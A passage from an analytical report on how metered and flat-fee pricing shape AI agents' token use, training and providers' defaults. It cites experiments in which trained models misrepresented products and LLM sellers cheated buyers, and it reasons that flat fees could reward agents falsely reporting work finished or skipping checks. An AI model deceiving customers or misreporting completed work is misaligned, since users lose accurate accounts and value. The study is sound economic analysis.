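### From revenue to behaviour

Every agent has more faults than its developer has time to fix. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing to run a coding agent, and 8% of that goes to rereading files needlessly. If customers pay a flat subscription, fixing the fault saves the company $8 million. If they pay by the token, at twice what the tokens cost to produce, the fix still saves $8 million but also removes $16 million of revenue. Unless lower bills lead customers to use the agent more, the company ends up $8 million worse off, so it will probably fix other faults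 first.

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader (such as a set of software tests or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the result works, a second round of checking can raise it and will rarely lower it, so the model learns to check twice.

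Graders that judge the quality of text often favour length as well. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding a model for length alone reproduced most of the improvement it got from training on human preferences. Billing doesn't cause this bias, but a developer paid by the token may lose revenue by correcting it.

The usual correction is to subtract a penalty for each token from the score, and the size of the penalty determines how long the agent keeps working. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of $4 per million tokens, the price the user pays, would teach the agent to stop at 4 million tokens. An engineer who based the penalty on the company's computing costs instead would set it at $2. The agent would then stop at 9 million tokens, and the user's bill would rise from $16 to $36, even though the engineer did nothing dishonest and 9 million is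 the best amount for the user and provider together.

Real graders rarely score in dollars, so a developer has to decide how many extra tokens a slightly better result is worth. It faces the same decision when it chooses which version of the model to release. Suppose one candidate solves 70% of test tasks at 60 cents each and another solves 71% at 90 cents. The second is better on success rate alone. A company with flat-fee customers would have to absorb the extra 30 cents, while a company with metered customers could pass it on.

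Default settings come last, and a company can change them in a day. They matter even for easy requests because a model on a high setting doesn't scale back its work when the task is simple, as Sun and colleagues found.

In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that agents will tend to act as if they were maximising the user's payment minus the cost of the work, either by design or because they absorb their provider's goals in training. Their main example is a decline in the performance of Anthropic's Claude Code on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes: the model now decided how long to think, and the default effort was a middle setting. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as raising the provider's profit. That makes sense for customers on a flat subscription, but for customers who pay by the token, less thinking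 also reduces revenue. The example shows that design decisions can change how much work an agent does, but it doesn't support the idea that metering makes agents do more.

### A plan to sell more and a weak motive to save

A company could deliberately train its agents to use more tokens. It would have to make revenue per task a goal, or test several defaults and keep the one that led to the highest bills. This would leave evidence in targets, dashboards and messages, and a fair number of employees would know about it.

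A weak motive to reduce use can affect training without anyone planning it, and it leaves little evidence. The training team wants higher success rates, the product team wants fewer complaints, and nobody's performance review depends on customers' bills. Under a flat fee, the finance department would ask why the agent reads the same file four times, but under metered pricing it has no reason to. The agent will then be more wasteful than it would have been under a flat fee, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

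A deliberate plan to inflate bills should make token use rise, while neglect of efficiency might only make it fall more slowly than it could have, since better models often need fewer steps anyway. A developer can therefore release a model each year that uses fewer tokens than the last and still do too little to reduce token use because of how it charges. Evidence that a company has cut token use counts strongly against a deliberate plan, but much less against neglect.

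Waste that nobody examined falls outside the strict definition of supplier-induced demand, although the customer pays the same for it.

### What happens when models take on a seller's aims

Neither route requires the model to have revenue as a goal, but some experiments have tested whether models adopt a seller's aims when trained or instructed to.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, a model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose the pitch they preferred. One method trained the model on the winning pitches, and the other also trained it to predict the customers' reasons. The researchers then tested both methods on 1,024 other products and used GPT-4o to check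 the pitches for claims that contradicted the product description.

| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.60% |

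Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, even though nobody rewarded it directly and the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increases are small in absolute terms. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing cited in the paper's summary, for example, is a rise from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The summary presents it alongside a 6.3% sales gain, but the two figures come from different training methods. Misrepresentation also did not clearly increase sales. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation and gained almost no sales from it.

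The results were more striking when the models wrote social media posts about news stories. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, while in Llama's it fell. Training on what an audience likes can therefore have unintended effects, but their size and even their direction depend on the model. The models were also rewarded for winning customers, not for selling them more work. If customers disliked large bills, a similar reward might make an agent more economical.

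In two further experiments, language models acted as the sellers in a market for credence goods. Four sellers compete for four buyers, and each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one. Only the seller can tell which. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 points and solves either problem, while the cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market keeps 1.6.

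In some of the experiment's markets, sellers could charge for the expensive treatment while providing the cheap one. In others they had to charge for the treatment they gave, which is closest to honest metered pricing. Under that rule, a seller earns most from whichever treatment has the larger markup. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 point from either treatment and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If the expensive treatment sold for 8, a selfish seller would recommend it to everybody. A provider with the same markup on every token has a similar incentive to oversell, since it always earns more by doing more work.

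Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. They ran 50 markets for each single-round version and 15 for each 16-round version. Sellers told to pursue their own interest tried to cheat buyers when they could, and so did sellers given no objective. Telling sellers to care about fairness or about everyone's total gain almost eliminated cheating in the single-round markets. In the 16-round markets, however, the sellers told to care about fairness gave many more buyers an expensive treatment they didn't need. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds made little difference to honesty.

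Buyers in these markets looked at prices and ignored markups, which would have revealed a seller's incentive. A company that compares agents by price per token makes a similar mistake.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), an earlier experiment, also included human players. Unless sellers were liable for solving the problem, markets with only language models produced no successful transactions, because sellers set aggressive prices and buyers did not trust them. Human buyers trusted model sellers less than human ones, but the model sellers earned more, at the buyers' expense.

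Erlei then let human sellers delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective, which is roughly the choice a developer makes. Most sellers delegated, and the two most popular objectives by far were self-interest and the greatest total gain for buyer and seller. When buyers could see the objective, sellers who had chosen to consider others took business from the selfish ones, and the market worked very well. That advantage disappeared when the objective was hidden, as it is for customers of real agents, who cannot inspect the reward used to train the model.

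These experiments show that a model can act on a seller's aims, but not that any developer has trained one to do so. In both credence-goods experiments, the models playing sellers got their aims from instructions, not training. Both experiments were also presented to the models as games for points, and GPT-5.1 may have treated winning as the task.

### Developers that penalise long outputs

Several developers have described training their models to write less. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025) says that the model's answers grew much longer during reinforcement learning, which the company calls overthinking. It responded by comparing the lengths of different attempts at the same problem. Each correct attempt earned an extra reward of

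0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

The shortest attempt gained half a point if it was correct, and the longest lost half a point. If attempts ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct one of 4,000 tokens would gain a quarter of a point. Wrong attempts could also lose points for length, but only correct ones could gain points.

For its next model, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, then cut off and penalized attempts that exceeded it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also describes a length penalty that covers agent tasks as well as reasoning. On a mathematics competition, a special version with a weaker penalty averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem instead of 16,000 and scored 96% instead of 93%. DeepSeek also trained it on different data, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

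An agent trained with a length penalty can still use many tokens. Kimi K2 was among the heaviest users of tokens in Bai and colleagues' coding experiment, despite its limits on output length. One likely reason is that a cap on output does little to discourage extra steps, and the customer also pays for the input at every step. A developer that wanted to reduce customers' bills would have to penalise the cost of the whole task.

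Developers also have their own reasons to limit length, since long attempts slow down training and use up hardware however customers pay. A length penalty therefore shows that a developer doesn't want unlimited output, but not that the penalty is as large as customers would choose. Moonshot and DeepSeek also release their models openly, so their penalties are weak evidence about a company that sells only closed models.

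### What a written rule can establish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the behaviour the company wants from its models. Most of it consists of instructions to the model, but a section called "No other objectives" also makes commitments about the company's own intentions. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The *Model Spec* also addresses overreach, such as an assistant that misunderstands a request to clean up the desktop and deletes every file. It recommends asking clarifying questions and keeping actions in proportion to the goal.

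Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. It calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success", which pays for the company's research and gives it influence over the industry. But Anthropic does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake. Claude may consider legal, financial or reputational harm that its own conduct could cause the company. Otherwise, Anthropic's interests should get no special weight when Claude advises or helps people.

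Published rules like these make it riskier for a company to secretly train its models to increase bills. An employee told to do so could point to the rules, and customers could accuse the company of misleading them. Outsiders can also test the models against the rules.

Rules against pursuing revenue do much less to prevent developers from neglecting the user's bill. A model that checks its work four times because its grader rewarded thoroughness isn't pursuing revenue, so it doesn't break such rules. A grader that compares two answers without seeing their prices can judge the one that cost four times as much to be better. A promise to optimise for the user's benefit would help more if it clearly counted the bill as a harm to the user.

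OpenAI explains that its document describes only the model, so the rules don't cover prices or many decisions about the software around the model. The company adds that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the whole document rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures average over many kinds of behaviour, so they don't measure how well the models follow the commitment about revenue.

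### Competition over the cost of a finished task

Anthropic has more to gain from longer tasks than most companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Yet Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

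Part of that saving came from Opus 5.5's price per token, which is 20% lower. If the mix of input and output stayed the same, tasks also used about 25% fewer tokens, because 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The prospectus sentence does not specify the tasks or the effort settings, and Anthropic lowered the default effort at the same launch, so some of the decline may come from the new default rather than from training. Either way, a company trying to raise consumption would be unlikely to advertise this result to investors.

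Anthropic can still gain from lower bills if customers respond by handing over more work. If the average bill per task fell by 40%, the company would need 67% more tasks to earn the same revenue. That is a large increase, but its total revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone.

Price competition also seems to have been strong. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* adds that the company cancelled an increase in the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. These decisions show that Anthropic worries about losing customers, but they don't show that it trains its agents to do less.

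Competition on the cost of finished tasks is the better safeguard, but it depends on customers measuring that cost. Large software companies can do so by running several models on the same backlog of bugs. This is less practical for an office that uses an agent for a different job every day. Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, so an employer would gain little from a careful comparison for any one of them.

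### Scarce and expensive computing

Scarce computing capacity can make unneeded work unprofitable. Anthropic's accounts suggest that scarcity weakened the incentive for such work in 2026 but perhaps did not remove it.

Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. On those figures, an average extra token was very profitable. In the third quarter, however, the company had to rent capacity at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) puts the short-term bill at $5 billion. Total spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, or from roughly $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to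 a loss of $567 million, although a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed.

If short-term capacity cost three times as much as the usual kind, a dollar's worth of tokens would cost 45 cents to serve instead of 15, and the company would still keep 55 cents. Expensive computing therefore weakens the incentive to sell unneeded work but does not necessarily eliminate it. The incentive would disappear only if the company could not buy more capacity at any price or had a better use for the same machines.

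Anthropic can also use its computing capacity for research. It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half, four times what it spent on serving customers. Managers who see wasted tokens as computing taken from the next model would have good reason to train agents to be brief, but how much they value that computing is not public.

This restraint may not last. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure, and it will owe much of the money whether or not customers use the capacity. If demand falls short once the new data centres open, the company will have idle machines and large fixed bills. Extra tokens would then cost it little more than electricity. Anthropic already says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

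Not everyone who buys or follows AI services expects this pressure to produce longer tasks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic will favour cost efficiency over greater capability in Claude Code in the near term. This is only a forecast, but investors care about costs as well as sales.

### How much customers restrain the provider

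Most of Anthropic's metered customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. If customers notice that an agent is wasting their money, Anthropic therefore risks losing later revenue. Forrester advises companies to resist long contracts and consider using several models, which would make leaving easier.

Spending limits also reduce the reward for waste. If a customer's staff always use up a limit of $1,000 a month, the provider earns $1,000 whether each repair costs 75 cents or $1.50. At the higher price, the customer gets 667 repairs instead of 1,333 and has a reason to try a rival. The provider gains from longer tasks only when a customer is spending less than its limit or raises the limit after reaching it.

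Anthropic has been moving customers to non-cancellable contracts that offer cheaper tokens in exchange for a minimum spend over several years. These contracts make it harder for customers to leave, but their effect on waste is less clear. If a company commits to spending $1 million and needs only $700,000 of tokens, Anthropic gains nothing from the next $300,000 of use and has to pay to serve it. Anthropic profits from extra use only once the customer passes the minimum, or if heavy use leads the customer to accept a higher minimum next time.

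All these restraints assume that buyers want to spend less, which has not always been true. Some employers rewarded staff for using large numbers of tokens because they believed heavy use showed enthusiasm for AI. An employee judged this way would prefer an agent that takes forty steps to one that takes twenty. The provider doesn't induce this extra demand, but has less reason to fix waste because of it. Customers complain less about long tasks, and a product team may reasonably conclude from the usage figures that customers like them.

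Scrutiny of AI spending seems to have increased since then. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described companies as entering a phase of "sticker shock". It cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. If customers have become more careful, developers have had a stronger reason to economise since mid-2026, and a study of billing would have to account for that.

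### How to test for an effect

Researchers could also apply the before-and-after comparison proposed for GitHub's framework to a developer's own models and defaults, again with a control group of rivals whose billing stayed the same.

Suppose a developer's agent uses 1 million tokens per solved task before a move from flat fees to metering and 900,000 a year later. If rivals' agents went from 1.2 million to 800,000 over the same year, they cut their use by a third while this developer's agent cut its use by a tenth. Had it kept pace, it would need about 667,000 tokens, so it uses 35% more than expected. A weak motive to save tokens would produce a gap like this, even though the agent's token use fell.

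Researchers would need to run the old and new models on the same tasks, at the default settings customers received, and account for differences in success rates. They should convert token counts into characters or dollars, since a new tokenizer can change the count for the same text. They should score optional work, such as second reviews and unrequested rewrites, separately from required edits, since billing is most likely to affect the optional work.

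Timing would help identify the cause. A company can change a default within days of a new price, but a model released two weeks after the price change was almost certainly in training long before it. An effect on training should therefore appear later than an effect on defaults, unless the company planned the new billing well in advance.

Anthropic's business plans offer one possible test of whether billing affects training, because new customers moved from a flat fee with an allowance to full metering in early 2026. The test is imperfect because Anthropic already sold tokens by volume to software developers, so the change affected only part of its revenue. Its computing costs also jumped later in the year, which would have counteracted any incentive from metering to increase token use.

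Causation could also run the other way. GitHub adopted metering because long sessions had become expensive, and other companies may have done the same. Consumption could then rise after a billing change only because it was already rising. Researchers should check whether consumption at the developer and its rivals followed similar trends before the change. They should also repeat the calculation for dates when no company changed its billing, to see how often a gap of the same size appears by chance. With only a handful of large developers, one company's result would prove little, and detecting anything but a large effect might take several billing changes.

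Researchers could run a quicker check where a company sells the same model both by subscription and by the token. If the company sets a higher default effort for customers who pay by the token, and their tasks are no harder, billing is a likely reason. The company might answer that these customers care more about quality. Researchers could test that by letting similar customers choose their own setting after seeing what each one costs.

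## Flat fees and the risk of doing too little

A subscriber on a $20 monthly plan pays the same whether the agent repairs the invoicing program in twenty steps or forty. Under this flat fee, the provider earns nothing from the extra steps but still pays for the computing they use. Rereading the same file fifty times costs the provider money, but so does a second round of tests that the programmer would have wanted.

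### The provider's choice under a flat fee

If the fee is F, the provider chooses the amount of work, x, that makes the following as large as possible:

F − (c + λ)x + α[B(x) − F]

Another million tokens costs the provider c + λ. It also adds B′(x) to the user's benefit, which the provider values at αB′(x). The provider stops where the two are equal:

B′(x) = (c + λ)/α

The fee doesn't appear in this rule because the provider collects it however much work the agent does, so raising the fee doesn't by itself lead to more work. A provider with an α of 1 chooses the socially optimal amount of work, as it does under metered pricing. If α is lower, the provider does too little work under a flat fee, but too much under metered pricing when it has idle machines.

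In the earlier worked example, B(x) is 20 ln(1 + x), a million tokens cost $2 to produce, and λ is zero. The social optimum is 9 million tokens, which gives the user and provider $28.05 between them.

| Agency weight (α) | Pricing | Tokens (millions) | User's gain and provider's profit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Metered | 12.3 | $27.14 |
| 0.8 | Flat fee | 7 | $27.59 |
| 0.2 | Metered | 13.3 | $26.60 |
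| 0.2 | Flat fee | 1 | $11.86 |

The flat fee does slightly better than the meter when the provider is fairly considerate. It does far worse when the provider is inconsiderate, because the first few million tokens are the most valuable and the last few are nearly worthless. (The metered provider with an α of 0.2 keeps adding work until the customer is about to leave, so it takes the whole $26.60 for itself.) Stopping after the first million tokens would do little harm on an easier task, where those tokens did almost all the useful work.

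Customers who can judge the result have some protection against too little work. If the fee came to $20 for this task, they would cancel unless the agent did at least 1.7 million tokens' worth of work. Customers who can't tell a thorough repair from a hasty one would not know to cancel.

Scarce capacity makes a flat-fee provider do even less. If λ rises to $2, the provider with an α of 0.8 stops at 3 million tokens instead of 7 million, while the social optimum falls to 4 million.

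### Laboratory doctors under both kinds of payment

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a patient got too much care or too little, because nobody knows exactly how much was right. An experimenter can set the right amount in advance. For *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) had 42 medical students in Bonn play doctors. Each student chose how many services, from zero to ten, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. A screen showed how every choice would affect the student's profit and the patient's benefit.

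Twenty students earned a fee for each service, and 22 received a fixed sum per patient. Both groups bore the cost of the services they provided. The students kept their profits, about €7 on average, and the patients' benefits became a donation towards real cataract operations. A student who cared only about money would have provided no services under the fixed sum, and ten services to most patients under the fee.

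| Patient's health | Services needed | Provided, fee-for-service | Provided, capitation | Benefit lost, fee-for-service | Benefit lost, capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| Poor | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |
| All patients | 5 | 6.60 | 4.40 | 10% | 13% |

Fee-for-service harmed healthy patients most, because the students gave them nearly twice the care they needed. Capitation harmed patients who needed more care. But the difference in harm between the two payment methods is statistically significant only for healthy patients. Among the sickest, the median loss was 5% under both methods, so a minority of severe cuts must account for the high average under capitation.

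The students also gave up a lot of money for their patients, and only 8% of their choices maximised profit. Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2015) likewise found too little care under capitation, but the shortfall was smaller than pure profit-seeking would produce. Their participants differed widely in how much they cared about patients.

In *Custom-made health-care*, Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2020) had 23 students of health-care subjects in Montreal treat both flat-fee patients and patients who paid by the service. On average, the students gave more than twice as much care to the patients who paid by the service, though the patients were otherwise identical. Roughly half of the students mostly pursued profit, and only one or two consistently put patients first. A company that sells the same model by subscription and by the token could similarly treat the two groups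 of customers differently.

Halfway through, the researchers cut the fixed payment by 20%. The students did not give capitated patients less care or fee-for-service patients more, although 23 students are too few to rule out a modest response. The formula for AI agents also implies no change, because the fee drops out of it.

Stinting can occur even when the decision-maker gains nothing from it. In *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes*, Reif, Hafner and Seebauer (2020) ran an experiment in which one participant played the insurer and lost money when treatment cost more. Under capitation, participants playing doctors received the same pay whatever treatment they chose. They still took the insurer's losses into account, which could leave patients with too little care. Practising doctors behaved much like students who knew that the experiment was about medicine. Similarly, a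 salaried engineer who doesn't profit from a cheaper agent might still cut its work to protect the company's computing budget.

The experiments may understate the influence of money. Real doctors probably don't know the best amount of care, according to The Incidental Economist's *Physicians care about patients and money*, and this leaves more room for other considerations. The participants also had medical training or an interest in health care, and one comparison cited in the review *Looking inside the lab* found that money affected medical students less than other students.

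### Capitation in practice

The field evidence on capitation that Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues review is more mixed than the American comparisons described earlier suggest. Gaynor and Gertler (1995) found that doctors in American group practices saw fewer patients per week after moving from fee-for-service to capitation. In a randomised trial by Davidson and colleagues (1992), patients whose doctors received high fees made more visits than patients whose doctors received capitation. But Hutchinson and colleagues (1996) found no difference in hospital use between the two payment methods in Ontario, and a Norwegian study found only a small effect after adjusting for differences between patients and between doctors.

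In the 1990s, some British general practices joined a scheme that gave them a fixed budget, and they adjusted their hospital activity in response. They increased it before joining, which raised the budget they would get, and cut back once they could keep what they didn't spend. Patients' needs are unlikely to have risen and fallen at the same times.

These studies count visits, tests and hospital care, so they can't show how much of the reduction was waste and how much was care that patients needed. Similarly, an AI agent developer that moves to flat fees and reduces token use by a third may have cut unnecessary work, necessary work, or some of both.

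### Cheap and costly customers

A provider with a fixed payment can also profit by changing whom it serves. *Creaming, Skimping and Dumping* (Ellis, 1998) models two providers that compete for patients. Creaming means giving patients who are cheap to treat more services than they need, to attract them. Skimping means giving costly patients too little care, and dumping means avoiding them altogether. In the model, a provider reimbursed for its costs gives everyone too much care, while one with a fixed payment creams the cheap patients and skimps on the costly ones.

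Suppose the 75-cent invoicing repair costs the provider half that to run. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks for ten such repairs, the provider spends $3.75 and keeps $16.25. If the subscriber asks for 200, the provider spends $75 and loses $55. The provider would therefore like to attract more light users, and to give heavy users shorter runs or persuade them to leave.

An insured patient who is sick might prefer a doctor who is paid for each service, because that doctor has a reason to do more. Heavy users of AI agents instead have reason to prefer a flat fee, because it saves them the most money. An AI company that offers unlimited use for a flat fee will therefore tend to attract the customers who cost it the most, and even a well-meaning company would probably have to limit their use.

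### Excluding automated use

The closest example of a provider avoiding costly customers is how Anthropic treats outside agent tools. On 5 April 2026, Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through tools such as OpenClaw, which can run an agent around the clock. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that subscribers could still use Claude in these tools if they paid by usage.

An OpenClaw agent that runs for a full day can use tokens worth $1,000 to $5,000 at Anthropic's list prices, according to an estimate in The Next Web (2026), while the top subscription cost $200 a month. Anthropic spent an average of 15 cents to serve a dollar's worth of tokens in the first half of the year. Even at that rate, one such agent would cost Anthropic more than the monthly fee in less than two days.

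The Decoder reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason and said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of these tools. That explanation is believable. The excluded users also lost a subsidy but kept their access, unlike a patient whom no doctor will treat. But Cherny also said that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products, so the rule helped Claude Code compete with rival frameworks as well as saving computing capacity.

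### Usage limits

Limits deal with heavy users less bluntly. OpenAI planned to give subscribers, from December 2026, a single token allowance for ChatGPT, its work assistant and its coding agent Codex. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reports that the company had not disclosed the allowance's size and that quick "Instant" chats would not count towards it. Leaving the cheapest kind of use unlimited looks a little like creaming, but it is also convenient for customers who don't want to worry about short questions.

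If customers can't check a usage limit, a provider can give them less for the same price. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reports that OpenAI had been undercounting some Codex requests. When OpenAI corrected the count, subscribers reached their limits sooner for the same fee, and the company gave no figures. The error had favoured customers, so the correction is not evidence of stinting, but subscribers could not verify it.

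Anthropic faces lawsuits over similar questions. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* describes a proposed class action alleging that plans sold as offering five and 20 times the usage of a cheaper plan provide far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reports that a court has let such a case proceed, and that calculations submitted to the court put one weekly limit at six times the cheaper plan's instead of 20. These are still allegations.

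Limits also weaken the main advantage of a flat fee. If a subscriber always uses up the allowance, a wasteful agent costs the provider nothing extra unless the subscriber cancels. If the subscriber can buy more usage beyond the limit, the provider may profit from the waste.

### Routing to cheaper models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a quick model and a slower reasoning model for each question. Many users thought the answers had become worse. The Decoder reported that some suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. Paying customers also had much smaller quotas for reasoning at first.

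OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed a fault in the automatic switch, which he said had been broken for part of the previous day and had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Fortune (2025) reports that the company then repaired the switch, raised usage limits and brought back the older GPT-4o.

The router's launch is poor evidence of stinting. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by SemiAnalysis, the router learned from when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. OpenAI didn't mention computing cost, although it presented the list as partial. The router also gave some users more computation than before, since over 99% of free users had never tried a reasoning model.

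A later change fits the incentive better. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending difficult questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. According to Gizmodo, the company said this would "maximize choice", and users could still select reasoning themselves. But the change mainly affected people who didn't select it, who now got the cheaper model even for difficult questions. OpenAI earns little or nothing from each of these users, so longer reasoning is almost purely a cost.

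Sometimes the alternative to a cheaper model is no service. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), paying ChatGPT users who reach the limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking move to a smaller model, and Codex offers users the option to switch to a smaller model when they reach 90% of the limit. Many subscribers would rather use a weaker model than wait. They are worse off only if they expected the stronger model for the whole month or don't notice the switch.

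### Lower default effort

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes in unusual detail how a provider came to do too little. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and the company traced the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used a disproportionate number of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster for most tasks. Users disagreed. The company made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, it restored the old default, calling the change "the wrong tradeoff".

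The 26 March change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug also prevented caching, and Anthropic believes this made some subscribers use up their limits faster. The bug probably raised Anthropic's computing costs too, so cost-cutting is unlikely to explain it.

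On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final response. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. When the company later ran a broader set of tests, performance fell 3% on one of them, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through its developer interface, where they pay by the token. One explanation is that Anthropic chooses the default settings and standing instructions for Claude Code, while software developers who use the interface choose their own. That is simpler than supposing that the company economised on subscribers, and some Claude Code customers also pay by the token. Saving tokens was one motive for the changes, because Anthropic wanted subscribers' allowances to last longer,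 but customers also benefit from that.

OpenAI has reduced effort for subscribers too. In January 2026 it shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking settings, saying that users "prefer faster responses", and in February it made another small cut to the standard setting. The January update also mistakenly shortened the "Extended" setting, which users select to get longer thinking, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it. This mistake saved OpenAI money, but its undercounting of Codex requests gave customers free usage, so the two errors do not suggest a consistent attempt to shortchange customers.

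Faster answers benefit users, and even a provider paid by the token might shorten thinking to please impatient ones. We therefore can't infer a provider's motive from the amount of reasoning alone. Stronger evidence would be a company repeatedly lowering effort after its own tests showed that subscribers preferred the slower, better answers.

In *An Old Problem in New Clothes*, Levine argues that a flat-fee provider profits by using as few tokens as it can while keeping customers subscribed. The reasoning is sound, but his main example is that Claude Code sometimes writes thorough code and sometimes does the bare minimum. That difference could come from ordinary variation between runs, which also affects token use.

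### What a flat fee would teach an agent

A flat fee gives a developer a good reason to fix needless rereading and to penalise long attempts in training. The risk is that the developer sets the penalty too high. In the worked example, the best penalty for the user and provider together was $2 per million tokens, but a provider with an α of 0.8 would prefer $2.50, and one with an α of 0.2 would prefer $10.

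Checks are an obvious thing to cut. Suppose three more steps of testing cost the provider 6.5 cents, half their list price, and a wrong invoice date would cost the user $50. The user and provider together gain from the tests if the chance of catching such a mistake is above about one in 770. A provider with an α of 0.2 would want the agent to run them only if the chance were above about one in 150. If α mostly reflects repeat business, α will be even lower for checks that users never see, because users won't cancel over a missing test they didn't know about.

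The same incentive favours an agent that stops early and reports that the work is finished, although a flat fee also partly discourages this. If the programmer notices that the date is still wrong, the provider has to pay for another attempt, whereas a metered provider would charge for it. Suppose stopping early saves 15 cents of computing and a second attempt costs 37.5 cents. Stopping early then saves the flat-fee provider money only if fewer than 40% of users come back. The flat fee is therefore most likely to encourage false claims of completion where users rarely discover them. Usage limits weaken the protection, because the second attempt counts against the subscriber's allowance.

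Anthropic directly mentions training only once in its account. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be verbose, which helped on hard problems but produced more output tokens, so the company used training as well as instructions to shorten its answers. This doesn't show that flat fees changed the model, since customers who pay by the token also save when it writes less. But the harm from the word limit shows how easily a developer can cut too much. The computing bill falls immediately, while the damage may go unnoticed until someone runs the right test.

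Subscribers and metered customers often use the same trained model, so a developer can't easily train it to skimp for only one group. The developer can still give each group different defaults, routing and limits. A company that earns most of its revenue from usage, as Anthropic does, therefore has more reason to economise on subscribers through those settings than through training. A company that depends mainly on subscriptions would have a stronger reason to train the model to do less.

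Flat fees do little to prevent most overreach. They remove the profit from a long, unrequested rewrite, so a provider has more reason to train the agent to ask first. But the provider saves almost nothing by preventing a short, harmful command, such as one that deletes the only copy of a password file. An agent trained too hard to save tokens might delete the file more often, because checking its contents first takes another step.

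## Fixed prices per task and payment by result

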